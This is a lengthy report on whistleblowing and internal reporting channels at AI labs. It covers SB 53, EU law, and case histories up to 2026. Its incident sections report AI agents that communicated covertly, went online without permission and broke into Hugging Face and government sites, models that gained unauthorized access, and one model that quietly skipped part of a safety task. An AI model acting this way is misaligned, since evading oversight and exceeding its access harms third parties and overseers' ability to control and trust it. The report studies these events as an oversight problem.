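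Other ratings have a similar weakness. OpenAI's low score for speak-up culture is based only on its safety framework. The company has a separate policy on raising concerns that offers anonymity and forbids retaliation, so a rater who counted that policy would presumably give a higher score, even if nothing had changed inside the company.

### Who can use California's channel, and for what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have to provide an anonymous channel. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework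 to meet the law's requirements.

The law gives the channel to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a lab loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An evaluator who tests for biological-weapons abilities should qualify, but an engineer who maintains the training software might not, even if they notice something alarming.

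The Institute for Law & AI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who is eligible for protection. The law generally doesn't cover contractors, even though labs often hire them to test models. OpenAI's own policy includes them.

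Covered employees can use the channel to report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

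- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

California (2025) requires the company to send each person who reports a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. The company therefore needs some way to reply to a person it can't identify, which a bare web form doesn't provide. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that those accused of wrongdoing in a report are not entitled to see that report or the response to it.

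Sharing reports with directors makes it harder for managers to hide a problem, but it could expose the reporter. Only people whom a report accuses of wrongdoing lose access to it. In a dispute about whether safeguards are good enough, the reporter may not be accusing anyone, so the executive who set the release date could receive the report. If the report includes the reporter's original text, the executive may recognize the argument or the writing style. The law doesn't specify whether a summary would be enough.

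### Promised response times and a release in two days

The table compares the two labs' published rules with what California requires. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are missing because they had not published full policies when AIWI compared the labs. SB 53's minimum requirements still apply to any of them that meet its thresholds.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concerns | Anthropic: RSP breaches | California's minimum |
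|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy | Any possible harm from OpenAI's technology | Possible breaches of the RSP | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 |
| Recipient | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Compliance or the Integrity Line, if normal discussion fails | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | The company decides |
| Independence | Check for conflicts of interest before an investigation | No stated check | A board member as a recipient if the report is about the officer | Accused officers and directors excluded from the quarterly reports |
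| Anonymity | Optional, with two-way messages | Optional, with two-way messages | Optional, through NAVEX | Required as an option |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement in 2 business days; update in 30 days | None | "Promptly" | Monthly updates |
| Board access | Audit Committee, in serious cases | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates | Quarterly, and promptly for serious substantiated reports | Quarterly |

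None of these deadlines would guarantee a timely check in the earlier example, where an engineer reported two days before a release that the team had tested the wrong model, and a repeat test took 24 hours. If OpenAI treated the report as misconduct and took the full two business days to acknowledge it, the engineer wouldn't hear back until the release. If it treated the report as a safety concern, no deadline would apply. Anthropic's promise to investigate "promptly" ought to mean within hours in such a case, but the company doesn't define the word. The monthly update that California requires could arrive four weeks after the release.

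A lab can act much faster than it has promised to, and a sensible compliance officer would probably phone an engineer straight away. But that depends on the officer understanding how urgent the report is. A lab could easily add a rule that someone must read every safety report within a few hours and ask whether it affects a planned release.

### How well SB 53 covers each kind of concern

SB 53 is most useful for reporting rule breaches. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a lab that skips a test its framework requires is probably breaking state law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities, or to someone at the company who can correct it, is protected from retaliation. Whether someone counts as a covered employee therefore matters less for rule breaches.

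The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An employee in California who knew that their company had publicly misdescribed its test results, as in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, would now have a specific rule to cite.

SB 53 may change how OpenAI should handle a skipped test. The company's definition of misconduct includes any violation of law related to the safe development of AI, intentional or not. If the Preparedness Framework is the one OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53, accidentally skipping a required test could count as misconduct, and the person who reported it would be entitled to the formal investigation. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by classifying all breaches of the framework as misconduct.

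Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls the RSP, a separate document, voluntary. If a breach of the RSP doesn't also breach the framework, the person who reports it may have only the company's promise as protection. When Anthropic published its reporting policy in 2025, it described such reports as legally protected, and AIWI said it would try to find out on what basis. SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the framework, but Anthropic's public description of its anonymous channel mentions only the RSP. The company has handled other kinds of wrongdoing through unpublished policies, and one of these may cover breaches of the framework.

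Coverage of hazards is much patchier. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short of the threshold, as would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either, however large it is. In Bullock and Arnold's case, the danger was a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The risk could qualify if a criminal gave the model a target and left it to work alone, but probably wouldn't if the criminal supervised each step. An evaluator can't know in advance which of these an attacker would do, and has little reason to think one is safer than the other.

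The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face raises a similar problem. Escaping control is one of the three kinds of incident the law covers, but an employee who saw the danger beforehand would also have needed reasonable grounds to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The law also lets employees use the channel if they honestly believe there is a danger, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could properly use the anonymous channel, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under this part of the law. This could affect an evaluator with one strange result that nobody has reproduced. The reports that most need anonymity may therefore have the weakest legal protection if anonymity fails.

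SB 53 offers less help with disputes over judgement. Suppose again that an engineer thinks a model has a 3% chance of causing a serious incident in its first year, and the head of safety thinks the chance is 0.1%. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no numerical threshold, so neither can tell whether 3% is enough. If the engineer has test results and a coherent argument, a court might well find the belief reasonable even though the head of safety sensibly disagrees. The law would then protect the engineer from punishment, but the company would only have to provide updates on its investigation and any action taken. It wouldn't have to find an independent expert, answer the argument or reconsider the release.

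Going to the state may not help much, because an agency could believe the engineer's report and still be unable to stop the release. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no breach of law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives labs' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

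### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. Courts can order temporary relief before the trial and must consider whether the punishment would scare other employees into silence. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

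These rules should help someone whose manager starts citing performance problems after they file a report. They are harder to use if the report was anonymous, because the employee would probably need evidence that the company knew or suspected who wrote it to show that it led to their dismissal. The manager can deny knowing, and if the channel worked as intended, there may be no record to contradict that. Retaliation is easier to prove for employees who report under their own names, though they are also more exposed to it. An anonymous reporter who starts to face retaliation may want to identify themselves to Compliance so that there is a record.

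California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the state's whistleblower protections, which is too little to deter a large lab. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because of the damages and publicity it brings.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and independent safety evaluators are not on the list. OpenAI lets staff go to any government authority without telling the company first, but it treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. According to OpenAI (2026), its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade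 secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Staff who work with outside evaluators can find it hard to tell what they are allowed to share. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

### European rules and proposals in Congress

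The EU's AI Act extends the whistleblower directive described earlier to people who report breaches of the Act. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models, has run an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask the reporter questions. Unlike SB 53's internal channel, the tool sends reports to people who have no stake in the lab's release date.

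OpenAI's appendix for EU countries includes the protections the directive adds. It covers former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers as well as current staff. Unless the law requires disclosure, OpenAI needs a reporter's explicit consent to share their identity, or information from which someone could deduce it, with anyone other than authorized personnel. Protecting that information is important in a small team, where describing a particular test can identify the reporter. If OpenAI follows the rule strictly, Compliance might need the reporter's permission before showing such a description to an engineer who could check it.

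The directive can also protect people who go public, which SB 53 does not list among its protected disclosures. OpenAI gives three situations in which this may apply:

- The person has already reported the problem internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- The person reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or to someone hiding or destroying evidence.

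European law protects reports about breaches of EU law, so it works best for broken rules. It could also cover some hazards, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and ignoring a newly discovered danger might break that duty. A dispute about a risk that the lab has properly assessed would be much harder to present as a breach. OpenAI's appendix protects good-faith reports even when it is uncertain whether the law has been broken, which should help employees who aren't lawyers.

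California's employment rules cover only people whose contracts are under California law. Many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London, which is outside both California and the EU, so two people on the same project who see the same problem could have quite different rights.

The leading proposal in Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues compared them with SB 53.

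The federal bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring 50 casualties or a particular kind of accident. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have a much better chance of qualifying. The amendment also covers contractors, including many of the people who test models professionally. Sayidali and colleagues, who support stronger protections, note that courts haven't read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would still give little help to someone who complains that the company accepts slightly too much risk, because that person may be unable to point to a specific danger.

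The bill would protect employees from retaliation but would not require labs to open an anonymous channel. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal to override state laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed both the bill and an override, employees could, depending on the final wording, gain stronger federal protection against retaliation while labs lost the legal duty to offer an anonymous channel, reply every month and show the reports to directors.

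## How safety problems at AI labs came to light, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, outsiders have learned about safety problems at OpenAI and Anthropic from departing staff, journalists, a company that OpenAI's models had hacked, and the labs' own reports. Nobody has publicly credited an anonymous reporting channel with revealing any of these problems.

Hearing of no fixes from a lab's anonymous channel is only weak evidence that the channel fails, because outsiders rarely learn of the fixes a working channel produces. If an evaluator anonymously reports a skipped test and the lab quietly runs it, neither has much reason to call a journalist. Suppose a lab's channel has led to ten fixes, each with a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders heard of none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the channel had never fixed anything, the chance would be 100%. Someone who initially thought these two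 cases equally likely would lower their probability that the channel works from 50% to about 45%.

Failures are much more visible than successes. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one journalist says that, in their experience, sources usually raise a concern informally more than once, and almost all then try an official channel and fail before approaching the media. But this account, like the SEC's award figures, leaves out people whose official reports succeeded.

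### Exit agreements and a security memo

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which led to the Right to Warn letter, is the earliest of these cases. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. Every departing employee who received the agreement knew its terms, as did whoever drafted it. Sam Altman said he hadn't known that the company could take back vested equity, though Vox found his signature on corporate documents that gave the company this power.

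OpenAI dropped the threat only after the press reported it. In July 2024, according to Transformer, insiders raised a related concern that the company's secrecy agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures, and a few months later it published its policy on raising concerns. An anonymous report might have helped if senior executives really didn't know what the agreements contained, but if they did know, they would have learned nothing from it.

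In early 2023 a hacker read internal messages in which OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. Executives told employees and board members that April but did not tell the public or federal law enforcement, according to Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets*. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company was far too vulnerable to theft by foreign governments. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had shared the memo with colleagues and senior leaders and then, after what he called a major security incident, with some board members.

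OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a planning document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that a memo he had written about security was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

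Whatever the reason for his dismissal, Aschenbrenner had sent the memo directly to board members, who had the authority to act on it, so he didn't need a reporting channel to reach them. He might have kept his job longer if he had sent it anonymously, but he had already shown a version to colleagues, so the board's copy would have been easy to trace.

### Dismissals for disputed reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as ChatGPT's "adult mode". According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said it dismissed her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Almost nobody could prove this was retaliation, as they point out, but an outsider can't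 rule it out either.

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026 are better documented. All three worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and Koch report what each of them says about the reason:

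- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working on a commitment between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she said IT never completed her request to remove it. She said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

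OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information, but it has not disclosed the details. The company said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied telling the news site The Information about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was hard to monitor. They wrote that the company's communication about their dismissals was making colleagues "afraid to speak", and they worried that it would use the dismissals to justify reducing or ending METR's access. OpenAI has since included METR among the outside evaluators it will embed in the company.

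An anonymous channel could hardly have protected Korbak, because he had to deal with METR under his own name. If his account is right, the dispute was over what he could share and how. A written list of what METR was allowed to see would have protected him better than an anonymous channel, and it would also have protected OpenAI if he did share more than he should have.

Aschenbrenner and the three researchers all lost their jobs over alleged mishandling of information. OpenAI may be using its secrecy rules to get rid of critics. It's also possible that people who worry about safety talk to outside experts more often and so break the rules more often, in which case they would lose their jobs more often even if the company enforced the rules evenly. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treats employees who share similar information but haven't criticized it,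 and the company has published nothing on this.

Colleagues deciding whether to speak up don't have that information either. Wang concluded that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI may have had good grounds for all of these dismissals, and employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. But even a justified dismissal can discourage colleagues from speaking up if it goes unexplained.

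### Resignations and confidential sources

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested. By the next day, his post had been displayed more than 115 million times.

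The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. He disagreed with the whole strategy of two companies, and a compliance team could do very little about that. By giving up his equity, he made it harder to argue that he was protecting his own finances, which an anonymous author couldn't have done.

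By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

In November more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models (Mills, *AI employees sound alarm*, 2026). Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

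Journalists usually know who their unnamed sources are, so these people were probably speaking confidentially rather than anonymously. The executives already knew about their worry. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

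Executives may not have known how many of their staff agreed. Two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, can't show whether most of the research staff agreed or only a small minority did. A garbled survey could give each company an estimate.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Some OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem about six weeks earlier. The dates in this account come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and WIRED. Below, an "agent" is a model that carries out a task on its own.

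| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the message board, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage. The leaders in charge don't know about the message board |
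| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without naming a culprit |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that OpenAI employees found clues in the company's logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI's account emphasizes the alert on the 19th.

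Staff at OpenAI noticed the message board in May but, the company says, did not yet understand what it meant. Word of it didn't reach the executives who needed to know. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that he and his colleagues "weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why nobody had told them, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

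The team may have seen the message board as a curiosity, told the wrong people, or assumed that security already knew. There is no public evidence that anyone kept quiet out of fear, the problem anonymity would have addressed. A rule requiring staff to tell the security team whenever a model goes online without permission would have worked in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the danger.

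If the team saw the activity on 26 May, a report that day would also have given OpenAI 46 days before the break-in began, long enough to complete an investigation of the median length in NAVEX's data (28 days). A slow channel is still much better than none for hazards that build up over weeks.

By 27 June only two weeks remained. That day's alert reached people who could have stopped the test, and they chose not to. They may not have known about the earlier observations, so it would be unfair to say they ignored a known danger. But collecting more reports wouldn't have been enough, because someone also had to put them together. The FAA had made a similar mistake before the Washington collision.

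OpenAI has since quarantined the model, delayed some training and invested in automated monitoring. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been useful, but the internal team made its observation weeks earlier. According to WIRED, OpenAI also plans to notify staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't respond quickly enough. This is a good default for human reports too, since an unanswered warning would then stop a test.

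### Later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

The public later learned that OpenAI's agents had also interfered with a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Koch, the founder of AIWI, and two other critics of OpenAI's conduct write that the company kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The Australian government didn't hear about the June Medicare breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

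Reporting an incident to executives achieves little if they already know about it and the people it harmed do not. OpenAI's policy allows employees to report incidents to a regulator. It is unclear whether anyone did, or when OpenAI's leaders learned about each incident.

OpenAI's admission of its role in the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing records of its own tests two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that the earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

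Casar had asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic that such an incident could happen, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. He wrote that Anthropic's reply did not answer these questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a staff member had raised the problem first.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the three incidents, so it would not be surprising if no one had noticed them before the review. Someone reading 100 runs a day in random order would take almost a year, on average, to reach the first incident. Reporting channels depend on somebody noticing a problem, and at this scale people will often need software to find it.

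### Eleven months without bioweapon filters

Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In August 2026 the company disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026 these filters had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk to models and rate the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

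A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have shown they were off. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. The company raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

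It is unclear who found the gap or whether anyone had reported it earlier. An anonymous channel should handle this kind of problem well, because an investigator could have checked the setting in minutes. Some contractors may have noticed the model answering questions it should have refused. But they had little reason to know that a filter was missing, and Anthropic describes its published safety channels as being for employees.

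Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through several other failures that Anthropic disclosed in the same document. Staff seem to have discovered these in the course of ordinary work:

- An agent that nobody was monitoring accidentally deleted other computing jobs, which drew attention to it.
- Someone manually reviewing a notebook found that a model had quietly avoided part of a safety research task three days earlier.
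- While investigating a recent model's behaviour, staff discovered that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models. Anthropic partly blamed poor communication between teams.

These cases suggest that much of what a lab learns about its mistakes comes from people doing their jobs and telling colleagues what they found. People don't normally count this as reporting, so a lab that looked only at its hotline would miss it.

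### The routes compared

| Case | Earlier warning from staff | How outsiders learned | Delay before outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Unclear; departing staff knew | A former employee who refused to sign, then the press | Unclear |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo | Yes, by name, to leaders and board members | He spoke publicly after his dismissal | Months |
| OpenAI executive's objection to a product | Yes, by name | Press, after her dismissal | Weeks |
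| Three OpenAI researchers | They raised concerns as part of their work | Press, then their open letter | About a week from dismissal to letter |
| Coxon and Robinson | Unclear | Resignations | Unclear |
| Fears about unreleased models | Yes, in internal debates | Confidential sources in the press | Unclear |
| Hugging Face breach | An internal team noticed; leaders did not hear | The victim | About 7 weeks from the team's observation |
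| Later OpenAI incidents | Unclear | Outside investigators in at least one case | Weeks to months |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Unclear; Anthropic did not answer | Anthropic, after a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's missing filters | Unclear | Anthropic's own report | About 15 months from the start |

"Unclear" appears often because labs rarely publish what staff said before an incident. Some of these problems may have first come to light through an anonymous report that the lab never mentioned.

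Dismissals are probably far more common among the cases that reach the press than among all cases, as with Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers, so we can't tell from press cases how often OpenAI or Anthropic punishes people for speaking up.

### Problems that leaders hadn't heard about and warnings they rejected

Most of the staff cases were about things leaders already knew. Aschenbrenner had given his memo to the board, the safety executive had objected to the launch, and the debates Mills describes were happening throughout both companies. But in the technical cases, either nobody seems to have noticed the problem for months or the people who noticed didn't tell the right executives.

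An anonymous channel is most useful when someone has noticed a problem, leaders don't know about it, and the person is too afraid to report it. Only the Hugging Face case clearly meets the first two conditions, and nobody has shown that it meets the third. Such cases may be more common than this suggests, because an employee who reveals a hidden fact may break a secrecy agreement, whereas one who argues that the company is moving too fast usually doesn't. Public critics will therefore tend to make arguments that executives have already heard, even if other employees are withholding facts that executives don't know.

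It is useful to classify cases by whether the person who made the decision knew about the concern beforehand. In early July, the leaders handling OpenAI's security incident did not know about the message board. The concern had not reached them, and better rules about whom to tell might have prevented the breach. Whoever approved the product that the safety executive opposed presumably knew her argument. If so, that person refused to act on it, and an anonymous channel would probably not have changed the decision.

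Executives may be right to reject a concern, either because they have better information or because they reasonably accept a risk that a researcher would not. But none of the public accounts of the staff cases includes a written answer to the argument, like the reply to a dissent memo, from before the dispute became public.

The exit agreements are harder to classify because the two sides disagree about what Altman knew. If he was unaware of the clause, a single report to the right person could have fixed the problem long before Kokotajlo had to choose between his equity and his right to criticize the company. If he knew, OpenAI changed its policy because of the publicity, which an internal channel could not have provided.

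## Measuring whether a lab's channel works

A company that receives many internal reports may have more problems, or it may just hear about more of them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

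CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. Compared with an average company, one roughly in the top sixth for use of its channel had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

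If heavy reporting were mainly a sign of serious problems, those companies should have faced more lawsuits, so the result is good evidence against treating a high count as bad news. It is much weaker evidence that the reports prevented lawsuits. The heavier users were also older and more profitable, and companies with weaker governance tended to use their channels less. A well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Welch explains in Security Magazine that the data came from NAVEX's system. Every company studied therefore had a channel, and the study can't show what happens without one.

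Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, because a lab that ignores a warning about a dangerous ability may not be sued until someone uses that ability.

### What zero reports mean

Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff and receives 1.5 reports of all kinds per 100 staff each year. If 2% of the reports concern AI safety, the lab should expect 3,000 × 0.015 × 0.02 = 0.9 safety reports a year. If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance of getting none in a year is *e* raised to minus the expected number, which is *e*^−0.9, or 41%. A working channel would therefore often receive no safety reports in a year.

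The newest benchmark is slightly higher, with the median organization in NAVEX's data receiving 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, but the figure depends heavily on what a company counts and on its industry. The health care median comes from NAVEX's *2026 Benchmark Guide* (2026).

| Benchmark | Reports per 100 staff | Expected safety reports | Chance of none in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 1.5 | 0.90 | 41% |
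| All organizations | 1.65 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Only web forms and hotlines counted | 1.06 | 0.64 | 53% |
| All routes counted, including talks with managers | 2.36 | 1.42 | 24% |
| Health care | 3.96 | 2.38 | 9% |

The 2% share is invented. The closest category in NAVEX's data, product quality and safety, made up 0.69% of reports, but staff at an AI lab probably think about product safety more than most employees do.

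A longer period without safety reports is stronger evidence that a channel is dead. Someone who initially thinks a channel is equally likely to be working or dead should lower the chance that it works to 27% after one year without a safety report, and to about 5% after three. These figures use the 1.65 benchmark and assume that a dead channel never receives any reports. But if only 0.69% of reports concern safety, the chance that the channel works is still 26% after three years without one.

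A board should also look at reports on subjects other than safety. At the median rate, a lab of this size would get about 50 reports a year in total. If it received none, staff probably don't know about the channel or don't trust it. If it received 50 about pay and rude colleagues but none about safety, staff can clearly find the channel but may think it is only for personnel complaints.

Small labs have particular reason to be careful with these benchmarks. NAVEX only includes organizations with at least ten reports, so a lab with 300 staff would need at least 3.3 reports per 100 staff to be included. The comparison therefore leaves out organizations of similar size that received fewer reports.

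### Other measures and how they mislead

**Staff awareness.** Almost everyone will recognize the hotline's name after a compulsory training video, so a lab can learn more by describing a skipped test in a survey and asking employees where they would report it and who would read the report. Correct answers don't show that employees trust the channel. The lab shouldn't wait for employees to ask about its reporting procedures, because one insider told AIWI that asking directly "feels uncomfortable".

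The share of reports that are anonymous can rise because people switch from named to anonymous reporting or because new people come forward. Counting named and anonymous reports separately helps to tell these apart. Suppose a lab receives 30 named and 20 anonymous reports one year, so that 40% are anonymous. The share would rise to 60% if the lab received 20 named and 30 anonymous reports the next year, which suggests that people switched. It would also rise to 60% with 30 named and 45 anonymous reports, but that looks more like new people coming forward.

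**Response times.** Automatic acknowledgements make the time to first reply look short, so a lab should measure how long it takes for someone to ask a useful question or start a check. The time to a decision can also mislead. In NAVEX's 2025 data, companies closed between 15% and 25% of cases on the day they arrived, depending on the category, but NAVEX warns that many of these cases had only moved to another department and were still under investigation. A lab's compliance team could similarly shorten its time to a decision by forwarding every technical report to the research staff and marking it closed. For a report about a planned release, the best measure is whether the lab reached a decision before the release.

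A lab could count the changes it made in response to reports, such as tests repeated, safeguards strengthened and releases delayed. Substantiation rates can't replace this count because a confirmed report doesn't always lead to a change. Companies in NAVEX's data took no action on 13.7% of substantiated reports and changed a policy in response to only 7.1%. However, a lab might claim credit for changes it had already planned, and the right decision in a dispute over risk may be to change nothing. Board members could learn more by reading a random sample of closed cases, including the original report and the reply.

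**Reporters' careers.** A year after each report, a lab can compare the reporter's pay, performance rating and projects with those of similar colleagues, and check whether the reporter has left. It can't do this for people who stayed anonymous, and there will be few named reporters to compare. Suppose three of eight named reporters leave within a year, at a lab where 15% of staff normally do. Three or more departures would happen by chance about 10% of the time. An outside reviewer should make the comparison, so that managers don't receive a list of people who complained.

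Counting confirmed cases of retaliation is a poor way to judge whether a channel works. Investigators substantiated only 16% of the retaliation reports in NAVEX's data, and NAVEX cautions that few reports of retaliation do not necessarily mean a low risk of it.

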